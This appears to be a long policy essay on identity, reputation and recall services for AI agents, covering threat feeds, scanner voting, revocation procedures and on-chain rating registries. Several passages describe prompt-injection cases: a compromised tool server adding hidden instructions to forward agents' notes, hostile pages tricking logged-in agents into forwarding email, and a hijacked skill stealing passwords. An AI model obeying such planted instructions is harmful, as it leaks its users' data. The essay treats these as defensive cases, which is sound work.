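A central service may also be the only party that can detect an attack spread across many organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an attacker who compromises a popular tool server. The server still returns the data that agents request, but adds hidden instructions, such as to forward the agent's working notes to a stranger. Within hours, agents at dozens of unconnected organisations are following these instructions. Each organisation may notice one odd request, but a service that receives reports from all of them can recognise the attack. The report also cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for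 AI agents, that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. One actor had posted 60 identical copies, all of which a single entry in the service's feed could have covered.

Agents also seem to be poor at spotting a hostile partner. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, compared with the roughly half that deceivers would win among competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and debates differ from purchases, but these results weaken the argument that every agent can protect itself. The owner of the washing machine, unlike a large company, can't hire people to watch an agent.

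### Identifiers and limits that loosen

A service must be able to identify an agent before it can withdraw the agent's credential. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed assigning identifiers to instances, such as a chat session, and thought them most justified where a system makes payments or contacts real people. With instance-level identifiers, a service could block an instance that defrauded a shop without affecting other customers of the same agent.

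Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, combined identifiers with three other tools:

- Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent. The name can stay private. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, for example for legal action.
- Certificates make claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it. The issuer can revoke them.
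- An agent channel is a separate entrance for agents to a website or payment service. If harmful instructions start spreading between agents, the operator can close this channel and keep serving people.

An identifier could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so the agent couldn't hide a harmful task by splitting it among them. But attackers can steal identifiers, and they could use leaked activity logs to work out which agents are worth hijacking.

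A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's authority according to its record. A new agent would face a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory supervision, and these limits would loosen as its reputation grew. For routine tasks, a score above a threshold could earn standing permission. In healthcare and other high-stakes fields, even an agent with a good score would get access for one task at a time, sometimes only after a person approved it. If it passed part of the task to another agent, it could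 hand over only the permissions that part required.

Graduated limits are better for newcomers than a single cutoff, since an unknown agent could still buy a 60-euro pump. The proposal for withdrawing authority is riskier. If an agent's score fell suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its access and that of any agents working for it. Yet the same paper warns of reputation sabotage, in which a customer tries to damage a competitor's agent by falsely reporting failures. A few dozen false complaints might then shut that agent down within minutes. The system should therefore respond to a sudden fall in score by lowering the agent's spending cap, and cancel its credential only if there is evidence of an attack.

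These proposals assume shared infrastructure, most of which doesn't exist on the open internet. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a group of organisations that agree on common rules can share an identity system and a tamper-evident log, and each can sign a record of what its own agents did. The signature stops the signer from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the account is true.

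Outside such groups, companies can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does so for self-hosted ones. Issuers that withdraw a credential also have difficulty notifying everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for months. If a failure spreads across several registries, no operator can stop it alone, and an operator that tried to halt them all would not know whether it had legal protection.

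### Official work on agent identity

NIST has been working on agent identity throughout 2026, but has not issued binding rules on it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments in January. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible demonstration project and asked how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

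In an August blog post based on those responses, NIST said that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades, and urged developers to build on existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens, the passes that software presents to a service. The guidelines apply to software in general, and a private company has to follow them only if a law or contract requires it.

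Other official documents are advisory too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts abroad recommend treating every agent as a separate identity with narrow permissions.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help meet this duty. However, a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" is enough to inform a customer, without giving a registry anything to revoke.

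For now, the rules that bind an agent's operator on this point are mostly contracts, such as a registry's terms or a payment network's conditions, and they apply only to operators who have agreed to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a government-funded standards body could issue identities to all agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites, but no such body has done so.

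### A recall, step by step

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose dividing power over a community of agents so that those who write the rules, the software that carries them out and the people who judge disputes can't take over each other's jobs. Their design runs on a blockchain and lets agents write many of the rules, but a reputation service doesn't need to copy those features. It should divide a recall in the same way, with one group writing the criteria for blocking, another applying them, and a third deciding whether a block was right.

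For the hijacked parts-diagram skill, the steps would be as follows:

1. **Report.** Anyone can report the skill, including a user, a researcher or a scanner. The service's intake staff record the time and check whether the reporter competes with the publisher. A report has no effect on its own.
2. **Evidence.** An analyst saves an exact copy of the files and runs the skill in isolation with a fake password. If the password appears in the skill's outgoing traffic, the analyst has strong evidence.
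3. **Temporary block.** The analyst on duty can block that version for up to six hours. A second person must agree if the block would affect a competitor or a very large number of agents. The registry stops downloads, and agents' software disables installed copies.
4. **Notice.** The service tells the publisher, who may not know about the hijacking. It also tells users to change their passwords, because disabling the skill won't recover stolen ones.
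5. **Review.** A reviewer who had no part in the block examines the evidence and any reply before the six hours end. The reviewer can extend the block for up to two working days if the facts are still unclear.
6. **Confirmation or release.** The reviewer either makes the block permanent or lifts it. The appeal procedure's rules on missed deadlines and corrections apply here too, and the publisher can still appeal against a confirmed block.

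The block covers only one version, so users can return to an earlier version that the service has checked. Recalling an agent's credential can follow the same steps, but the temporary measure should usually be a lower spending cap.

Ruan and Zhang also let software freeze suspicious activity when people fail to act. A reputation service could allow this at night for an exact copy of a file that a reviewer has already confirmed as malicious. An unfamiliar file should wait for the analyst on duty.

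### Six hours of delay or six hours of wrongful blocking

The analyst in step 3 has to act before knowing whether the skill is malicious. The analyst can work out how sure to be by comparing the harm each mistake would cause. The figures below are invented.

Agents run the skill 500 times an hour. If it is malicious, 2% of runs lead to a loss averaging 300 euros. The expected loss is 500 × 0.02 × 300 = 3,000 euros an hour, or 18,000 euros for a six-hour delay. If the skill is harmless, each refused run costs its user 1 euro in wasted time. A wrongful six-hour block then costs users 3,000 euros and the publisher perhaps 600 in lost income, a total of 3,600.

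Let *p* be the probability that the skill is malicious. Blocking is better when *p* × 18,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 3,600, which is true when *p* is above 3,600 ÷ 21,600, or about 17%.

A single scanner flag would rarely justify the block. In the earlier calculation, with 1 skill in 100 harmful, VirusTotal's precision was about 1.6%. To raise the probability that the skill is malicious from 1.6% to 17%, the analyst needs further evidence that is about 12 times as likely to appear if the skill is malicious as if it is harmless. Catching the skill sending out a fake password would easily be enough.

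The answer is different for a company's signing key. Suppose a platform's agents carry out 10,000 tasks an hour, each refused task costs 2 euros, and a thief with the key could steal 30,000 euros in six hours. Payments above 100 euros make up 2% of the tasks but would account for 24,000 euros of the theft.

| Six-hour block | Loss prevented if the threat is real | Cost if the block is wrong | Block if the probability is above |
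|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the skill | 18,000 euros | 3,600 euros | 17% |
| Everything signed with the platform's key | 30,000 euros | 120,000 euros | 80% |
| Only the platform's payments above 100 euros | 24,000 euros | 2,400 euros | 9% |

The narrow block prevents most of the theft and does a fiftieth of the harm that blocking the whole platform would, so the service can use it on much weaker evidence. A service that can only allow or block a whole platform will often have to choose between acting too late and doing more damage than the thief.

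The table assumes the harm grows steadily, but an attack that spreads between agents can accelerate. If 10 agents are infected and the number doubles every hour, 640 will be infected after six hours. The harm from a wrongful block can also grow if stored copies of the block last longer than the six hours. The calculation also counts a euro lost by the publisher the same as a euro lost by a thief's victim. A service that blocks on a 17% chance will usually be wrong and should consider compensating the publishers it wrongly blocks.

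### What a feed can't restrain

A feed can restrain an agent only if the agent's own software checks the feed or the agent must pass through a gate that checks it. The owner of a hostile agent won't install the feed, so the service depends on gates that the agent needs, such as payment networks and online shops. A blocked agent may still be able to drop its identifier and return as an unknown visitor. To prevent that, the gate has to refuse or limit every agent without an identifier, including the honest one that runs on the washing machine owner's computer.

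A good record also doesn't guarantee good conduct later. An agent can behave well until it gets a chance to steal a large sum, and loosening its limits increases how much it can steal. Suppose a selling agent may take orders of up to 60 euros at first and up to 5,000 euros after 100 good sales. If its owner can fake a sale for 1 euro in fees, the owner can spend 100 euros on a good record and then use the agent to steal 5,000 euros. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can also build a record by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest that agents put down a deposit before starting work, which would help here if the deposit grew with the limit.

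Owners can replace their agents' identities or sell them along with their history. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, researchers could trace Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Tying every agent to a verified person would let a service discount praise that one owner's agents give each other, but it wouldn't detect an owner who rents out a verified account.

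Finally, identifying an agent reveals little about the intent behind its actions. A hostile web page can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them, and a reliable agent may carry out a criminal's instructions. The criminal can also split a harmful job among several agents so that each part looks innocent to the agent doing it. Services therefore need to check risky actions when they happen, even if the agent has a good record.

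### Who should hold the power to block

| | Company | Industry body | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely speed | Minutes or hours | Days, or hours under rules agreed in advance | Weeks or more, unless it has emergency powers |
| Main advantage | Sees attacks and controls the software | Combines evidence from several firms | Can bind those who never signed up |
| Main danger | Favours its own business | Large members shut out newcomers | Blocks critics or political opponents |
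| Best suited to | Temporary blocks on one file, page or credential | Lasting blocks across several services, shared rules and outside reviews | Bans on people or businesses, and legal duties |

A company should be able to impose temporary blocks because nobody else can act fast enough. Its power should end when the block expires, unless a separate reviewer confirms the block. A company can also make lasting decisions about its own registry, since a publisher may have alternatives.

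If a block would shut a publisher out of most registries at once, an industry body is a better judge than any single member. Competitors can cooperate on this kind of work. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. But competitors that jointly exclude a business may break competition law, so the body needs published criteria and reviewers who don't work for its members. It could also rehearse a joint pause, with a fixed maximum length, for attacks that spread across registries. Lawmakers would need to decide what protection operators have when they take part.

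Public authorities are poorly suited to updating a list of bad links every day, and the history of informal government pressure is another reason not to give them that job. But they should decide whether to ban a person or business from using agents altogether, because such a ban can end someone's livelihood and should come with a hearing and a right to appeal in court.

A public authority should also decide whether every agent must carry an identifier. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers. If the largest networks began refusing all unidentified agents by default, identifiers would become compulsory in practice, even though no lawmaker had weighed those risks.

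## Choosing between one service, several services and open registries

An operator can limit any one company's power to block its agent by choosing where the agent gets verdicts and how its software combines them. The agent can ask one service, ask several and count their votes, check signed credentials on its own machine, or read ratings from an open registry that anyone can write to.

| Design | Accuracy | Cost | Delay | Resistance to manipulation | Ease of exit |
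|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | Depends on that service | One subscription, or free | One lookup | An attacker has to fool one company | Hard without a tested substitute |
| Several services with a vote | Better, if their errors are independent | Several subscriptions | The slowest answer the rule needs | An attacker may have to fool several | Easy to drop one |
| Signed credentials | Depends on the issuer's checks, and goes out of date | A fee to the issuer | Almost none, except to check for revocation | Hard to forge, but an issuer can be careless | Easy if other issuers use the same format |
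| Open registry | Poor so far | Free to read, and cents or less to write | One lookup, or none with a local copy | Weak unless someone filters the ratings | Easy to leave, but scores may mean something else elsewhere |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI consortium could sign a credential stating that an agent is competent to translate legal documents. In an example from Kroehl, a credential lets a shopping agent place orders but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages, limits how often it can act, and expires after three months. A shop can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. But the shop still has to check whether the issuer has revoked the credential, and Kroehl's system refuses the agent if the revocation server doesn't respond. An outage there could stop agents just as an outage at a rating service would.

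### Counting votes

Suppose three scanners examine skills and make their mistakes independently. Each flags 60% of harmful skills and 15% of harmless ones. If the agent blocks a skill when at least two scanners flag it, its chance of blocking a harmful one is:

1. All three flag it: 0.6³ = 0.216.
2. Exactly two flag it: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432.
3. The total is 0.648, or about 65%.

The same calculation with 0.15 in place of 0.6 gives a false-positive rate of about 6%. If the agent blocks a skill whenever at least one service flags it, it catches 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of harmful skills and blocks 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 skills, 100 of them harmful.

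| Rule | Harmful skills blocked, of 100 | Harmless skills blocked, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner alone | 60 | 1,485 | 3.9% |
| Any one of three | 94 | 3,820 | 2.4% |
| At least two of three | 65 | 601 | 9.7% |
| All three | 22 | 33 | 39% |

The two-of-three rule misses fewer harmful skills than a single scanner and blocks fewer harmless ones. Whether a looser or stricter rule would be better depends on how bad each error is. Requiring one flag instead of two catches about 29 more harmful skills but blocks about 3,219 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a harmful skill is at least 112 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If it is less than about 13 times as bad, requiring all three flags is better than requiring two. Both thresholds rise if fewer than 1 in 100 skills are harmful.

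The rule also affects how long an agent waits and how much outages disrupt it. An agent that asks all three scanners at once can act as soon as two agree, but under the any-one rule it must wait for all three before proceeding. If each scanner is independently unavailable 1% of the time, at least one answer will be missing about 3% of the time. At least two scanners will answer 99.97% of the time, though they may disagree.

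### When the calculation fails

Suppose two of the three scanners resell the same feed. They always return the same verdict, so they decide every case under the two-of-three rule. The operator is paying three vendors but again catches only 60% of harmful skills and blocks 15% of harmless ones, the same as with a single scanner. The any-one rule now catches 84% of harmful skills and blocks 28% of harmless ones.

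Scanners that look for different things cause the opposite problem. Suppose one looks for known malware, another for hidden instructions and the third for excessive permissions. Each catches 90% of its own type and never flags the other two. If each harmful skill has only one of these problems, none will get two flags, so the two-of-three rule blocks none of them. The any-one rule blocks 90%. ClawHub's scanners seem to have been closer to this case, since most of the skills they flagged were flagged by only one scanner.

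An operator should count votes only among services that assess the same thing. A specialist service that tests well on one type of threat can block that type without agreement from the others.

### How little threat feeds overlap

Companies buy threat-intelligence feeds, which list the addresses, domains and files that attackers use. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. One of the researchers had access to both feeds as an intern at a company that bought them. Such vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The two vendors in the study claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries about those groups from 2013 to 2018 appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of entry. When an entry appeared in both, one vendor added it, on average, more than a month after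 the other.

Each vendor evidently missed most of what the other saw, and even together they may not have seen everything. Free feeds can instead overlap too much. About 80% of the addresses on each of two free lists also appeared on the other, so a vote between those two would add little. Bouwman and colleagues had picked free feeds because they were likely to share entries.

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of dangerous domains with a week of lookups on a research and education network in June 2025. Users looked up 1.79 million different names. By the published counts, 3,140 of these were on at least one list, 30 were on two and none were on all three. A rule that blocked only names on at least two lists would have ignored 99% of the matches. Nobody checked which names were really dangerous, so the ignored matches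 could be missed threats or avoided false alarms. The researchers attributed the differences partly to curators defining "threat" differently. One curator blocked a popular domain that another deliberately left off.

The 2020 overlap figure seems more likely to mean that paid feeds add substantial coverage, because a second feed that shares few entries with the first supplies mostly new ones. A buyer would still need to test whether the new entries are correct and relevant. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) instead takes the figure as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage.

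### ERC-8004's three registries

An open registry has no company that decides who may rate whom. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for such registries on blockchains, has three parts, which Ethereum's draft describes:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and says where to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from the agent's clients. Each entry can link to a file with further evidence, such as proof of payment.
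- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the work after putting down a deposit, which it would lose for a false report.

Under the draft, security is meant to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. The draft also required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to the draft, authorisation would only partly prevent fake ratings. The function now in use has neither restriction (Quicknode, 2026).

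### What the ratings on three blockchains were worth

Xiong, Li and colleagues studied ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026). For each chain, they collected every registration and rating from the standard's launch there, in late January or early February, to 13 May. They also collected the files that these entries linked to, the fees people paid to write the entries, and payments to the agents. They found no working validation registry on any of the three chains.

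To find coordinated raters, the researchers looked at who had paid for each rater's account:

1. For each address that had written a rating, they found the address that first sent it the chain's own currency, which it needs to pay fees.
2. They followed these first payments back to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to one group.
3. They joined groups across chains when the same address had funded raters on more than one.
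4. They ignored funders that were programs rather than ordinary accounts, since unrelated people may use the same program.
5. They deleted all ratings by the flagged groups and recalculated each agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registered agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
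| Addresses that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those addresses flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left without feedback after the deletion | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove coordination, because an exchange or an employer can fund the accounts of many people who act independently. But the raters' behaviour makes coordination more likely. Groups of raters went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, and one address on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

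There are reasons to doubt the ratings even without tracing funders. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of the raters had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there typically use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, points out that ERC-8004 establishes which address wrote a rating but makes evidence of completed work optional.

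Changing a score was also cheap. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and buyers trust any agent that averages at least 90. An attacker can raise the average to 90 by adding *n* × (90 − *m*) / 10 ratings of 100. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two. The median agent on each chain needed only one, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

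The contract sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one rating can also ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average, which would stop this attack. But a median helps only if most ratings are honest, and the flagged groups wrote 96.3% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% of those on Base.

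The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in total, so there was little to steal in this market. Established shops would bring more real customers and therefore more honest ratings, but they would also give attackers more reason to cheat.

### What open writing solves

The ratings come from few sources, even where nobody has shown coordination. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with figures to 1 September 2026) counted 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses across the blockchains it could measure. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 ratings, and on the Gnosis chain, a single address wrote every rating. A buyer's agent that checks only whether a seller has ratings would miss this concentration.

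Letting anyone write to a registry does solve some of the problems with a private service. No operator can refuse a customer's rating or quietly delete it, and any application can read the same records. The pump dealer could see every complaint and reply to it. Outsiders can also audit the whole system, which nobody outside Experian could do with its registry. Researchers found these faults in a few months through such an audit.

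A registry that lets anyone post ratings can't show that two raters are different people, that either of them bought anything, or that a score of 80 means the same thing to both. Someone has to decide which raters to count. ERC-8004 leaves this to other services, and if most agents used the same one, that service would have much the same power as a private rating company. Registries can instead vet sellers before they join. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a marketplace that resists fake identities, notes that vetting keeps them out but can't keep up as the number of services grows, and makes every newcomer depend on one authority's approval.

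### Three proposals

*AgentValve* limits how much money fake ratings can put at risk. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has reason to trust. A purchase of the 60-euro pump would work like this:

1. Software looks for a chain of trust from the buyer to the dealer in which every link has at least 60 euros unused.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the chain, sends the payment and reserves 60 euros on each link.
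3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the 60 euros for other payments. If the buyer complains, the links lose that amount permanently.

Suppose honest agents have extended only two links of 10 euros each to a fraudster. The fraudster can invent a thousand shops that vouch for one another, but honest buyers together can still risk no more than 20 euros. The fraudster has to win more trust from honest agents to raise that limit.

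A hostile buyer can also make false complaints to use up honest sellers' trust. *AgentValve* limits this damage to a multiple of what the buyer has paid honest sellers. With chains of at most four links, 100 euros of purchases could destroy up to 300 euros of trust, which is still a large loss for a small shop. The design needs a starting set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, and a new seller pays one of them for its first link. Whoever picks that set has some control over who can trade.

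The developers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and simulated attacks that used up to 10,000 fake identities. Losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. The test involved no real shoppers or fraudsters.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task an agent does, so that a score doesn't mix unrelated kinds of work. A result would count for more if an expert checked it than if an automatic test did. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50, but it has also done 30 security audits, reviewed by experts, with an 85% success rate. A single score would probably favour the first agent for a security audit, whereas separate records favour the second.

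The weakness of this approach is that each record contains fewer jobs. If an agent has completed 100 jobs without a failure, a buyer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%. If those jobs are split evenly between ten records, a buyer who sees only one record can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%. Chishti and colleagues have described the idea but haven't built or tested it, and they list how to treat newcomers as an open problem.

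MolTrust already signs verdicts that anyone can recompute, but its registry held only dozens of agents in June 2026. Kroehl says its defences against fake identities have not been tested under attack. His plan for checking a marketplace's admission rules would require at least 101 participants in four independent clusters, with no participant holding more than 10% of the voting weight. So far the calculation can be demonstrated only on a test network, which requires at least 11 participants in three clusters.

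Recalculating a score does not correct errors in the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a particular site, but not that the report was right. If 50 invented customers praise a dealer, everyone who recalculates the dealer's score will get the same inflated number.

### Choosing by stakes and reversibility

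None of these three proposals is ready to protect a large payment. An operator choosing today can start from the following table.

| Stakes | Can the action be undone? | Where verdicts should come from | What a flag should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | One service | Make the agent skip the item and tell its user |
| Low | No | One service, with a small spending limit | Make the agent look for an alternative |
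| High | Yes | Several services under a two-of-three rule, with a local signature check | Block the item until someone reviews it |
| High | No | Several services, with a credential or other proof of identity | Send the decision to a person, even if only one service objects |

Open ratings are not in the table because they are too easy to fake to settle any of these cases. They can still give an agent a reason to look more closely, particularly if a bad rating comes with proof of payment.

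**Reading a page.** The agent looking for a pump may open hundreds of pages, so it needs a fast check with few false alarms. One link-checking service is enough if the agent isn't logged in to any accounts and sends no personal data. If its browser is logged in to the owner's email, a hostile page could trick the agent into forwarding messages, which nobody can undo. In that case, the operator should treat reading an unfamiliar page as a high-stakes action, or have the agent read it in a separate browser with no accounts.

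**Installing a skill.** The agent first checks the publisher's signature on its own machine. It then runs the skill through three scanners that look for the same kinds of threat, counting any that share an engine or language model as one. It blocks the skill if two scanners flag it or if one finds an exact match with known malware. Requiring two flags is reasonable while the skill runs in isolation and the owner can delete it. Once the skill can read passwords, the harm may be permanent, so a person should review even a single flag.

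**Sending a payment.** Suppose three services rate sellers with the error rates from the voting example, 1 dealer in 100 is a fraud, and refusing an honest dealer costs 2 euros. For the 60-euro pump, a fraud costs 30 times as much as a wrongful refusal, which is within the range of 13 to 112 where the two-of-three rule is cheapest. For a 500-euro bank transfer the ratio is 250, which favours acting on any single flag. If the agent refused to pay whenever one service raised a flag, every service would have a veto over large purchases, and about 39% of honest dealers would lose the sale. The agent should instead show its owner the objection and the name on the receiving account, and let the owner decide. A fixed spending limit caps the loss from frauds that all three services miss.
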